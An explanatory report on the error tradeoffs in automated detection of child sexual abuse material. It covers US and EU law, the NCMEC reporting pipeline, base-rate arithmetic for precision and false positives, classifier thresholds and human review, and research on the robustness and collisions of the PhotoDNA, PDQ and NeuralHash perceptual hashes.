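# Error tradeoffs in automated detection of child sexual abuse online

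## What the systems look for and what follows a flag

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. People trade it through ordinary email, cloud storage, social media and messaging services, and some of them also use those services to approach children. No company has enough staff to review everything its customers upload, so many use software to flag possible abuse in uploads and, in some cases, private messages. Companies in the United States, and many elsewhere, report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private American nonprofit founded in 1984. Its CyberTipline, launched in 1998, passes the reports to police around the world.

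A flag can lead to the rescue of a child, but it can also lead to an innocent person losing an account and being visited by the police. A false positive is an item or person flagged wrongly, and a false negative is abuse that the system failed to flag. Companies can adjust the software to shift the balance between these errors, but "reducing one error rate typically increases the other", according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

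### The three targets

Known material is CSAM that analysts have already confirmed and whose fingerprint, or hash, is on a shared list. To find it, a service computes a hash of each upload and compares it with the list. As NCMEC explains in *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*, a cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA gives similar values for pictures that look alike, so it can still match a picture after resizing or light editing.

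New material is CSAM that isn't on any list, whether newly made, newly found or AI-generated. Because there is no fingerprint to compare it with, a service has to use a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM.

Grooming is building a relationship with a child in order to abuse them sexually. EU law calls it solicitation. It may not involve images, so the software analyses the text of a conversation, or data about who is writing to whom, for warning signs such as a large age difference. Of the five companies that sent the European Commission figures for 2023 and 2024, only Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported detecting grooming.

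Most of what companies report appears to be known material, though they do not usually publish the split between known and new material. Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it sends to NCMEC is known. Because new material is harder to detect, Google's figure is a poor guide to how much of it is in circulation.

### Who runs the systems, and under what law

The companies run the software themselves, often using tools built by one of the largest among them. Microsoft co-developed PhotoDNA and offers it to qualified organisations, Google shares a classifier with certain partners, and Meta released its perceptual hash, PDQ, as open source. Apple built its own hash but dropped its plan to use it after critics objected, as it was free to do.

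US federal law requires companies to report apparent CSAM but not to search for it. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that obtains "actual knowledge" of such material must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. The section does not require companies to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for abuse. Congress amended the section again in December 2025 but did not change that clause, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

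The reason is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat the companies as the government's agents and throw out evidence they found without a warrant. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation for the wording of section 2258A, in a passage quoted by the technology blog Techdirt. The Stanford study drew on interviews with 66 people in companies, NCMEC, police forces and the courts.

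The rules differ in the European Union, where privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages and a company needs an exemption to scan them. The current exemption, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), permits companies to scan webmail and messages for child sexual abuse but does not require them to. It does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. An earlier version lapsed on 3 April 2026, and member states completed their vote on the replacement on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The replacement runs until 3 April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026), while negotiations over a permanent law continue.

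### From the flag to the police

When a customer of an American service uploads a photograph and the software flags it, the flag may be wrong. The hash list may contain a picture that is not CSAM, a perceptual hash may match an unrelated photograph, or a classifier may give a family snapshot too high a score. NCMEC's analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to NCMEC's list, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026) explains that companies' databases can also include material that platforms identified themselves. NCMEC's review does not cover those entries. If the software misses a photograph of abuse, none of the later steps happens, and only a complaint from another user or a separate investigation is likely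 to reveal it.

Once a photograph is flagged, Section 2258A lets the company decide whether an employee looks at it. The EU's interim regulation is stricter for two of the three targets. A person must confirm suspected new material or grooming before the company reports it, but the company can report a match with known material without review. Google, among others, told the European Commission that its analysts audit what hash matching detects, though this does not necessarily mean they see every item. Review is the first chance for a person to catch a false positive, but a reviewer can also introduce one, for example by misjudging the age of the person in the picture.

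The company then removes the photograph and may suspend the account. An employee of a non-governmental organisation told Grossman and colleagues that a platform can detect, report and suspend in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months. A wrongly flagged customer may therefore lose an account long before anyone outside the company has considered the evidence, and an appeal is the customer's first chance to correct the mistake. Under the interim regulation, a company that removes content or blocks an account must tell the user how to seek redress from the company, from a supervisory authority and in court, but section 2258A contains no such right.

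The company then sends a report to the CyberTipline. The statute lists what the report may include, such as the user's email and internet addresses, the location, the image and the whole conversation around it, but leaves the choice to the company's "sole discretion". Some companies send very little. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. Grossman and colleagues also heard of inaccurate data, and of companies not ticking the "Suspected Meme" box for pictures that are technically illegal but that people share as jokes or in outrage. Such omissions deprive later reviewers of details they could use to tell a trivial report from an urgent one, even when the flag is correct.

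At NCMEC, software compares reported files with those that analysts have already labelled, so that staff can concentrate on newer imagery. Analysts record the type of content and the apparent age of the child, and NCMEC tries to locate the user and, where it can, the victim. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. An analyst who opens a reported photograph may see that it shows no abuse, but if the analyst labels it wrongly, the software will repeat the error whenever the same file arrives.

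Grossman and colleagues found that court decisions had led NCMEC to stop vetting a file unless the company reporting it confirmed that a person had reviewed it or that it was publicly available. A photograph flagged by software can therefore reach the police without anyone having looked at it.

NCMEC sends most reports abroad. In 2025, 77% concerned uploads or other conduct by users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and the origin of the remaining 14% was unknown. Domestic reports go to federal agencies or to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, which may investigate a report, hand it to local police or set it aside. If nobody at the company has viewed the photograph, many officers will get a warrant before opening it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by viewing, without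 a warrant, email attachments that Google had flagged. *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that this ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. Getting a warrant protects the user's privacy but delays the discovery that the flag was wrong or that a child is in danger.

Officers may need further warrants or subpoenas to identify the user. An internet address points to a connection that a whole household may share, so officers can suspect the wrong person even when the software has classified the photograph correctly.

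The process can be fast. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a US Senate subcommittee about a February 2026 report containing images of the abuse of an infant boy. Analysts judged that the images were newly made and used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana. Police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of the referral.

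Estimates that Grossman and colleagues collected suggest that between 5% and 7.6% of the reports that reach the American task forces lead to an arrest. The rest are not necessarily false positives. Some contain too little information to pursue, some concern memes or old files whose victims are already safe, and the police and courts lack the capacity to pursue everyone. Officers also cannot easily tell which reports will uncover continuing abuse, because these can look nearly identical on arrival to reports that lead nowhere.

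If police bring a charge, prosecutors, defence lawyers and a court examine the evidence again, but by then a false positive has done most of its damage. Officers have no legal duty to tell NCMEC how a report ended, so if they discover a mistake, the company whose software made it may never find out.

### Reports, files and cases

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Part of the fall in 2024 came from NCMEC's decision to let companies bundle reports about the same viral content, and it has cautioned against reading the lower total as less harm, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Reports of online enticement, which includes grooming, rose by 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million, and NCMEC attributes part of that growth to the new duty to report under the REPORT Act. The yearly totals therefore reflect changes in the law and in how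 companies file reports, as well as the amount of abuse. Just over 300 companies sent at least one report in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total.

A report is a single submission that can contain many files. According to Google's figures for EU messaging in 2023, published by the European Commission, the company identified 1,558 items of content, sent 734 reports to NCMEC, and named 635 accounts as having sent at least one item. Worldwide, the reports of 2025 contained 61.8 million files. These included 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique; the rest were copies. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years in the material submitted to NCMEC. Hundreds of reports may also concern the same offender.

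"Case" has no settled meaning. In the Commission's tables, Yubo's 7,720 cases for 2023 are accounts that Yubo suspended. At NCMEC, a case is an instance of exploitation that analysts follow to identify the child. Shehan put the number of new cases in 2025 at more than 11,000, compared with 21.3 million reports.

A large number of reports may also contain nothing police can act on. In 2025 Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports about possible CSAM in data for training AI models. None of the reports contained usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC sorts the reports it receives into referrals, which give police enough information to act, and informational reports, which either don't or concern imagery that has gone viral. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports for the year. Those figures add up to about 2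 million more than the number of reports it received, so they cannot be shares of a single total.

None of these figures is a count of flags. Even a perfect count of reports would not measure either kind of error, because it would leave out flags that a company's own reviewers dismiss and abuse that the software misses.

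## Error rates, base rates and thresholds

To count a system's errors, an evaluator must know whether the system flagged each item and whether the item is abusive. These two facts sort the items into four groups.

| | Abusive item | Innocent item |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive | False positive |
| Not flagged | False negative | True negative |

Choosing the column takes human judgement, and people disagree about some images. The labels that an evaluator accepts as correct are the ground truth, and every error rate depends on them. Four ratios summarise the table:

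- Recall is the share of abusive items that the system flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are abusive: (true positives + false negatives) / all items.

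People often confuse the false positive rate with precision because both depend on the number of false positives. The false positive rate is the probability that a user's innocent photograph will be flagged. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that do show abuse, so employees who review flags can use it to estimate how many will turn out to be innocent.

The base rate connects the two. If a service scans N items, the abusive ones number N × base rate, and the system flags N × base rate × recall of them. The innocent items number N × (1 − base rate), and the system flags N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate of those. Dividing the true positives by all the flags cancels N and leaves:

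precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When abusive items are very rare, even a tiny false positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

### A classifier on Microsoft's traffic

Microsoft scanned more than 9.6 billion images and videos on its email and messaging services worldwide in 2024 and identified over 26,000 of them as CSAM. That is about one item in 370,000.

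Microsoft used only hash matching. If it had instead run a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% over the same items, and the classifier had caught all 26,000 abusive ones, it would also have flagged about 9.6 million innocent items, or 369 for each abusive one. Its precision would have been near 0.3%, meaning that more than 99% of its flags would have been wrong despite the low false positive rate.

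A much better classifier could still produce more false flags than true ones. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, a heise online article on warnings by the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer and the political scientist Vera Wilde, uses an error rate of 0.001% as its example of a figure that sounds negligible. On Microsoft's traffic, a false positive rate of 0.001% would mean 96,000 false flags a year, nearly four for each true one. To reach 99% precision, the classifier could make only one false flag for every 99 true ones, or about 263 a year, which is a false positive rate of about 1 in 37 million. If it caught only 80% of the abusive items, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 46 million.

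These calculations treat 26,000 as the number of abusive items among the 9.6 billion, but that is only the number Microsoft found. Hash matching missed any new material and any known images that the software failed to match, so the true base rate is unknown and probably higher. If there were ten times as many abusive items as Microsoft found, the precision of the 0.1% classifier would be about 2.6%, and if there were a hundred times as many, about 21%. Most flags would still be false unless the services had carried roughly 9.6 million abusive items, some 370 times the number found.

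A rate per item can also understate the risk to a person. Someone who sends 1,000 innocent pictures through a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In practice the errors are not independent, and a parent with many bath-time photographs runs a higher risk than someone who photographs birds.

The base rate depends on whose files the system scans. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, makes this point with research from ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit for prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The unit found false positive rates of 5% to 7% in classifiers for material already seized from suspects. If such a classifier has a false positive rate of 6% and a recall of 95%, and one file in ten on a suspect's computer is abusive, its precision on that computer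 is 64%, which could save an investigator a great deal of time. On Microsoft's traffic, the same classifier would raise 576 million false flags, with a precision below 0.005%.

A company could raise the base rate, and therefore the precision, by running a classifier only on accounts that have already matched known material. The classifier would then miss any abuse material on other accounts.

### The Commission's 99%

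The European Commission's 2025 report on the interim regulation states that Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure does not follow from the first. By the formula, both can hold only if the base rate is 9% for a classifier that catches everything, or 11% for one that catches 80%. A classifier with high recall would therefore achieve both only if roughly one tested item in ten were CSAM. On Microsoft's services, that would have meant around 960 million abusive items in a year.

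A test set might plausibly contain one abusive image in ten, because a developer needs plenty of them to measure recall. Precision measured on that set does not apply to a service where abuse is far rarer. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, but only if the test images resemble the images people send on the service.

The Commission's cited source does not contain the 0.1% figure. Thorn (2021) announced that its product Safer had hashed over 6.7 billion files since 2019, "with a 99% precision in detecting both known and unknown CSAM". It gave no false positive rate and did not explain how it measured precision. Because Safer also matches hashes, the 99% may not describe the classifier alone.

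Other numbers in the announcement make 0.1% look implausible. Safer's users had identified over 183,000 CSAM files by then. A false positive rate of 0.1% on 6.7 billion files would have produced 6.7 million false flags and a precision below 3%. A precision of 99% would have required a false positive rate of about 1 in 3.6 million. This check is rough because Thorn did not say whether the classifier had run on all 6.7 billion files, but the two false positive rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

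The source of the 0.1% is unclear. At a precision of 99%, 1% of flags are wrong, and precision would have to be 99.9% for that share to be 0.1%. The Commission may therefore have mistaken the share of flags that are wrong for the share of innocent items that the system flags, and also combined figures for two different settings.

The Commission also uses the word "accuracy" for three different measures: how well classifiers for new material avoid false positives, the share of Yubo's grooming flags that moderators confirmed, and, in academic research on grooming, the share of all predictions that are correct. The last measure is not very informative when the target is rare. If Microsoft's count is complete, a program that never flagged anything would have been correct on 99.9997% of the items.

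People on both sides of the European debate mix up these measures. Child Safety in Europe's *Fact-check*, which defends the proposed EU law, answers a claim about high false positive rates by saying that companies tune their tools for "extremely high precision rates". High precision would address the worry about innocent people, since few of those flagged would be innocent, but the fact-check cites no figure or test. The article by heise online, which is critical of mass scanning, equates an error rate of 0.001% with a "hit rate" of 99.999%, but a system with a false positive rate of 0.001% could find nearly all of the abuse or hardly any of it.

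### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the lowest score at which a classifier flags an item. In practice, the scores of abusive and innocent images overlap, so no threshold can sort them all correctly. For example, a snapshot of a child in a bath may score higher than a dark, blurred image of abuse. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures.

Each threshold produces a false positive rate and a recall. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from a threshold so high that the system flags nothing to one so low that it flags everything.

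An invented classifier can show how steep the choice becomes. Suppose that the scores of innocent and abusive images each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the average abusive image scores four standard deviations above the average innocent one, so that the two curves barely overlap. On 9.6 billion items, 26,000 of them abusive, the company could choose among settings such as these:

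| False positive rate | Recall | False flags | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 96 million | 24,800 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 9.6 million | 21,300 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 96,000 | 10,300 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 12% | 960 | 3,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2% | 10 | 600 | 98% |

To make nearly every flag correct, the company would have to miss nearly all of the abuse. The exact numbers mean little, because real scores do not follow bell curves and results at the strictest thresholds depend on the few innocent images with the highest scores. But the pattern holds wherever the scores overlap and the target is this rare.

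The total number of errors changes along the curve, although heise online's article claims that it stays the same. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the invented classifier makes about 9.6 million errors, almost all of them false flags. At 1 in 10 million, it makes about 24,000, almost all of them missed abuse. A company that keeps the same classifier and moves the threshold can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. A better classifier separates the scores more widely and can reduce both.

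The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose an item has a probability p of being abusive. If the system flags it, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If the system lets it pass, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the better choice when letting the item pass would cost more, which happens when:

p > cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative)

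If missing an abusive image is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the system should flag any image that is more likely than not to be abusive. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls from 50% to 1%, and if a false flag is 99 times as bad as a miss, it rises to 99%.

The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and innocent images, and a score of 0.9 correctly indicates a 90% chance of abuse in that mixture. Such a score raises the odds of abuse from even to nine to one, a ninefold increase. On Microsoft's traffic the odds start at about 1 to 369,000, so the same increase gives a chance of only about 1 in 41,000, rather than 90%.

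### Who sets the costs

In practice each company sets its own detection threshold, for grooming as well as for images, and nothing in the European Commission's report suggests that companies weigh false positives against missed cases in the same way.

The *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services* (December 2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, asks a company that uses perceptual hash matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". The company should consider the risk and prevalence of CSAM on its service, the proportion of detected content that is a false positive, how well its systems identify false positives, and the importance of not passing them to the police. It should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it struck it. The provisions on this balance set no minimum recall and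 no maximum share of false positives, so two companies could consider the same factors, document their decisions and choose very different thresholds.

The company that chooses the threshold bears only some of the consequences. Missed abuse harms children, a false flag harms the user, and police and prosecutors spend time on the reports. Wilde reports that the 13 prosecutors who handle this work at ZAC NRW completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025 and are working at capacity. A company that considered only its moderators' wages and its own reputation would have little reason to consider the prosecutors' workload.

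The same unit's work shows how the harm from each kind of error depends on the setting. Its research classifiers allow more false positives in order to miss less, because overlooking evidence on a seized device is the greater risk. Police already have grounds to suspect the owner, and checking an extra innocent file takes an investigator a little time. By contrast, a false flag on the account of someone not under suspicion can start an investigation.

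### What human review changes

Human review makes a false flag less harmful if it happens before any action against the user. Suppose a company considers a wrongful suspension and report as bad as a missed image. If its software acts alone, it should flag only items that are more than 50% likely to be abuse material. Now suppose an employee checks each flag first and never makes a mistake, and each check, counting wages and the intrusion on the user, is one-thousandth as bad as a wrongful report. The right threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the system can catch far more abuse.

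But reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the innocent items they review, the average harm from a false flag is 11 times as great, and the threshold should be about 1.1%.

Human review would work less well on Microsoft's traffic. If each of the 9.6 million false flags took ten seconds to check, the work would take about 15 full-time employees a year, which a company of that size could afford. But those employees would look at 9.6 million innocent pictures from private messages. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of them, 96,000 innocent items would go forward alongside at most 26,000 abusive ones, and the precision after review would be only about 21%. To reach 99% precision, reviewers could wrongly confirm no more than about one innocent item in 37,000.

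Child Safety in Europe argues that a company's reviewers and NCMEC's analysts are very unlikely both to misjudge an image. Two checks catch more mistakes than one, but multiplying their error rates understates the chance that both are wrong, because an image that misleads the first reviewer, such as a photograph of an adult who looks much younger, is more likely than most to mislead the second. Review can also add false negatives, when a reviewer dismisses a correct flag.

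Under Ofcom's draft code, a company should decide how much to spend on review based on how accurate its matching is, give priority to content more likely to be a false positive, and keep statistics on how many false positives it finds. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) similarly bases the amount of review on the company's confidence in its matches, which may be lower when it has set the software to favour recall. A threshold and a review policy therefore have to be judged together. A false positive rate that would be reckless if the software suspended accounts by itself may be reasonable if a careful person checks every flag first.

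### How much testing a low error rate needs

These calculations assume the error rates are known, but someone has to measure them, and measuring very low rates requires very large tests. Suppose a system flags none of n independently chosen innocent images. Its false positive rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

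By the statistical rule of three, a test of n independent trials with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A system with a higher error rate would finish such a test without an error less than one time in 20.

A test that produces no false flags on 10,000 innocent images supports a false positive rate below 0.03%, which would still allow up to 2.9 million false flags on Microsoft's traffic. For 99% precision, Microsoft would need a rate of 1 in 37 million, and supporting that would take about 110 million innocent images with no false flags. The Commission repeats a rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, which would take some 150 billion error-free trials to support by testing alone.

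The trials also have to be independent and resemble the traffic on the service. Ten thousand frames from a few holiday videos provide much less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs, and testing a classifier on landscapes provides almost no information about how it performs on pictures of children.

Missed abuse is harder to measure, because the evaluator has to look for it among the items the system did not flag. Suppose Microsoft's analysts inspected a million of those items at random and found no abuse. By the rule of three, there could still be up to three abusive items per million. Across 9.6 billion items, that is about 29,000, more than Microsoft found in the year.

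## Matching known images

Companies claim lower error rates for hash matching than for any other kind of detection, and the interim regulation lets them report a match without anyone looking at it. How reliable matching is depends on how a service converts an image into a hash, or digital fingerprint, and how similar two hashes must be for the service to treat the images as the same.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

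An exact, or cryptographic, hash such as MD5 depends on every bit of a file. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long, so the chance that an innocent file accidentally has the same hash as any entry on a list of 9 million is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. A false positive from exact matching therefore almost always means that the list contains a wrong entry.

Exact matching misses copies of a known image that have been altered even slightly. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, explain that pictures of abuse often change this way as people share them, for example when an offender adds a watermark or a service converts the file to another format. In a police investigation, each miss means that someone has to look at the same abuse again. Dalins and colleagues estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian policing.

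A perceptual hash describes the picture rather than the file. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, outline a process that most of these hashes follow in some form:

1. The program normalises the picture, usually by turning it grey and shrinking it to a small fixed size. This discards the fine detail that compression and resizing alter.
2. It extracts features from what remains, such as the position of edges or the broad pattern of light and dark.
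3. It rounds the features into a hash of fixed length.
4. It measures the distance between this hash and the hashes on the list, and flags the picture if any distance is at or below the threshold.

A smaller distance means a closer match, so a service flags more pictures by raising this threshold, whereas it would lower a classifier's threshold to do the same.

Unrelated pictures can match because the hash keeps so little of each one. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image dataset, shows groups of pictures whose hashes differ by only one bit under pHash, a popular open-source hash. One group contains a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. After shrinking, each looks like a blob on an empty background. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checking to catch such false matches.

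### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, and it is still the most widely used of these tools. Microsoft has not published the algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs its likely steps from what its creators have disclosed. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it separately adds up the increases and decreases in brightness, horizontally and vertically, to get four numbers between 0 and 255. The hash is the resulting list of 144 numbers.

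The usual way to compare two PhotoDNA hashes, x and y, appears to be the Euclidean distance:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

The distance can range from 0 to 3,060. At a distance of 150, the paired numbers typically differ by about 12. Steinebach knew of no official threshold.

Meta's PDQ, which grew out of pHash, reduces a picture to a 16 by 16 grid of values that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. Each of the 256 bits in the hash records whether one value is above the median. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, and PDQ's developers recommend treating 30 or fewer differing bits as a match.

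The bits of a hash are not independent, because real pictures have a lot in common. For example, the sky is usually at the top, and a portrait has a head near the middle. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would come that close about once in 10³⁸ comparisons. An error rate calculated this way from the length of the hash can be very small but have little to do with how the hash behaves.

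Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images that Australian police had confirmed as abuse material. Nearly all the images (99.96%) still matched their originals after a change of file format, but just over half failed to match after the researchers pasted a large, opaque police logo into a corner. Cropping less than 5% of a picture was also enough to prevent a match. The researchers noticed that some bits of the hash tended to be 0 and others 1, particularly among the abuse images, and suggested that pictures of one genre share features, as passport photographs do. Such similarities make false matches within the genre more likely.

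Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit hash of an image. The hash is used only to tell whether two pictures are the same, unlike a classifier, which identifies what a picture shows. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others and found that the hashes of unrelated pictures typically differed in about half their bits for both PDQ and NeuralHash. PDQ's distances clustered tightly around that value, which leaves few accidental near matches. They could not include PhotoDNA because Microsoft restricts access to it.

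### The claim of one in 50 billion

The best-known error rate for PhotoDNA began as a design requirement. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) quotes four conditions that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of CSAM, avoid extracting identifiable content, and misclassify an image as CSAM "at a rate of no more than one in 50 billion".

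Farid later called such conditions unrealistic. In SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), he agreed with the interviewer that the companies had been "set up to fail", and said that meeting any one of the conditions would have been impossible then "and even today". He added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem. PhotoDNA solves the narrower problem of finding copies of known images.

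The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (2011) offers some early evidence of accuracy. It reports, citing Farid, that Microsoft had scanned 1 billion images without finding a false positive. If someone checked every match, the rule of three supports an error rate below about 1 in 330 million. That is a good result, but it is not nearly enough to support a rate of 1 in 50 billion.

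The figure reached a wider audience through Farid's (2019) written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*. He put PhotoDNA's expected error rate at "approximately 1 in 50 billion", without describing a test or a method. He contrasted this with an image classifier that was wrong about one time in ten, and said AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to compete. That comparison makes sense only if he meant an error rate per image.

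In 2023 the European Commission wrote that the rate was "estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing", but it cited only Farid's testimony, which gave the figure as an expectation rather than a test result. The Commission repeated the estimate in a 2025 report and left out the word "estimated" in the conclusions.

*PhotoDNA*, a document from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, puts the likelihood of a PhotoDNA false positive at 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than 1 in 1 trillion, which he suspects may combine test results with mathematical assumptions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel knew of no independent, rigorous evaluation that confirmed the claims made for PhotoDNA.

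### What Steinebach tested

Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, tested for both kinds of error using 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which are hard for a perceptual hash to distinguish. He compressed or cropped each photograph and checked whether it still matched its original. He also compared the originals with one another to see whether different photographs matched.

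| PhotoDNA threshold | Matched after heavy compression | Matched after losing 9 rows and columns | Matched after losing 19 rows and columns | Originals matching a different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.6% |

The photographs were 400 pixels on their longer side, so a viewer would hardly notice the loss of 19 rows and columns. Most of those crops go undetected at every threshold in the table, and the higher thresholds already produce false matches. Cropping reduced matches less for bigger pictures. In a second set, where most were 640 pixels long, about 87% still matched at a threshold of 150 after losing nine rows and columns.

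Steinebach used that second set, 160,000 everyday photographs from a research collection called COCO, for a larger test of false matches. He picked 600 pictures and searched all the others for each one's nearest neighbours. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest, at 221, seemed to come from a series taken within a short time.

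He concluded that a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise, but warned that a service checking billions of images against a larger list might need a lower one. The warning was sensible, because his two tests covered only about 98 million pairs of images. Finding no false match in that many pairs supports an error rate below roughly 1 in 33 million, but the tests would almost certainly have missed an error that occurs once in 20 billion pairs.

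### False matches among celebrity photographs

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of KU Leuven in Belgium, made a far larger comparison. They used leaked code to compute PhotoDNA hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from CelebA, a public research dataset. They did not alter any picture to provoke an error. They compared every photograph with every other, then judged by eye whether the matching pictures were really the same, counting doubtful pairs as correct matches.

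The researchers identified at least 4,629 near-duplicates of other images that the hash should have matched, and counted how many it missed. They tested NeuralHash this way on both the original photographs and blurred versions, because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide an offender's identity.

| Hash and pictures | False collisions | Missed duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
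| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, original photographs | 12 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 12 | 65.9% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 57.9% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 47.3% |

The closest two different images under PhotoDNA were at a distance of 144, well below the 200 at which Steinebach had still found no false matches. In a comparison set of photographs without people, neither hash produced any false collisions.

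The distribution of NeuralHash's bits helps explain why the two sets differ. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for about half of all pictures and is independent of the others. NeuralHash came close to this for the pictures without people. For the faces, 30 of its 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of bits were correlated. The hashes of portraits therefore fall within a small part of the possible range. Among the unblurred faces, the 96-bit hash produced about as many collisions as an ideal 31-bit hash would. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash produced about as many as an ideal hash of 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 bits at a threshold of 175.

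In *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, Dwyer reported different pictures with identical hashes in a general collection of images, so the problem isn't confined to faces.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted as duplicates both pictures with a different filter and separate shots with very similar poses. A hash designed to find copies of one photograph wouldn't necessarily be expected to match two shots of the same person. This probably explains part of the gap between their 24.1% miss rate and the roughly 1% that Steinebach found after compression. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches, although Apple's documents indicate that its system would also accept near matches. Accepting near matches would reduce the misses but add false collisions.

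Apple told the researchers that it acknowledged the problems, had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. The researchers report "constructive discussions" with Microsoft about fixing the shortcomings and state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

### Pairs, photographs and accounts

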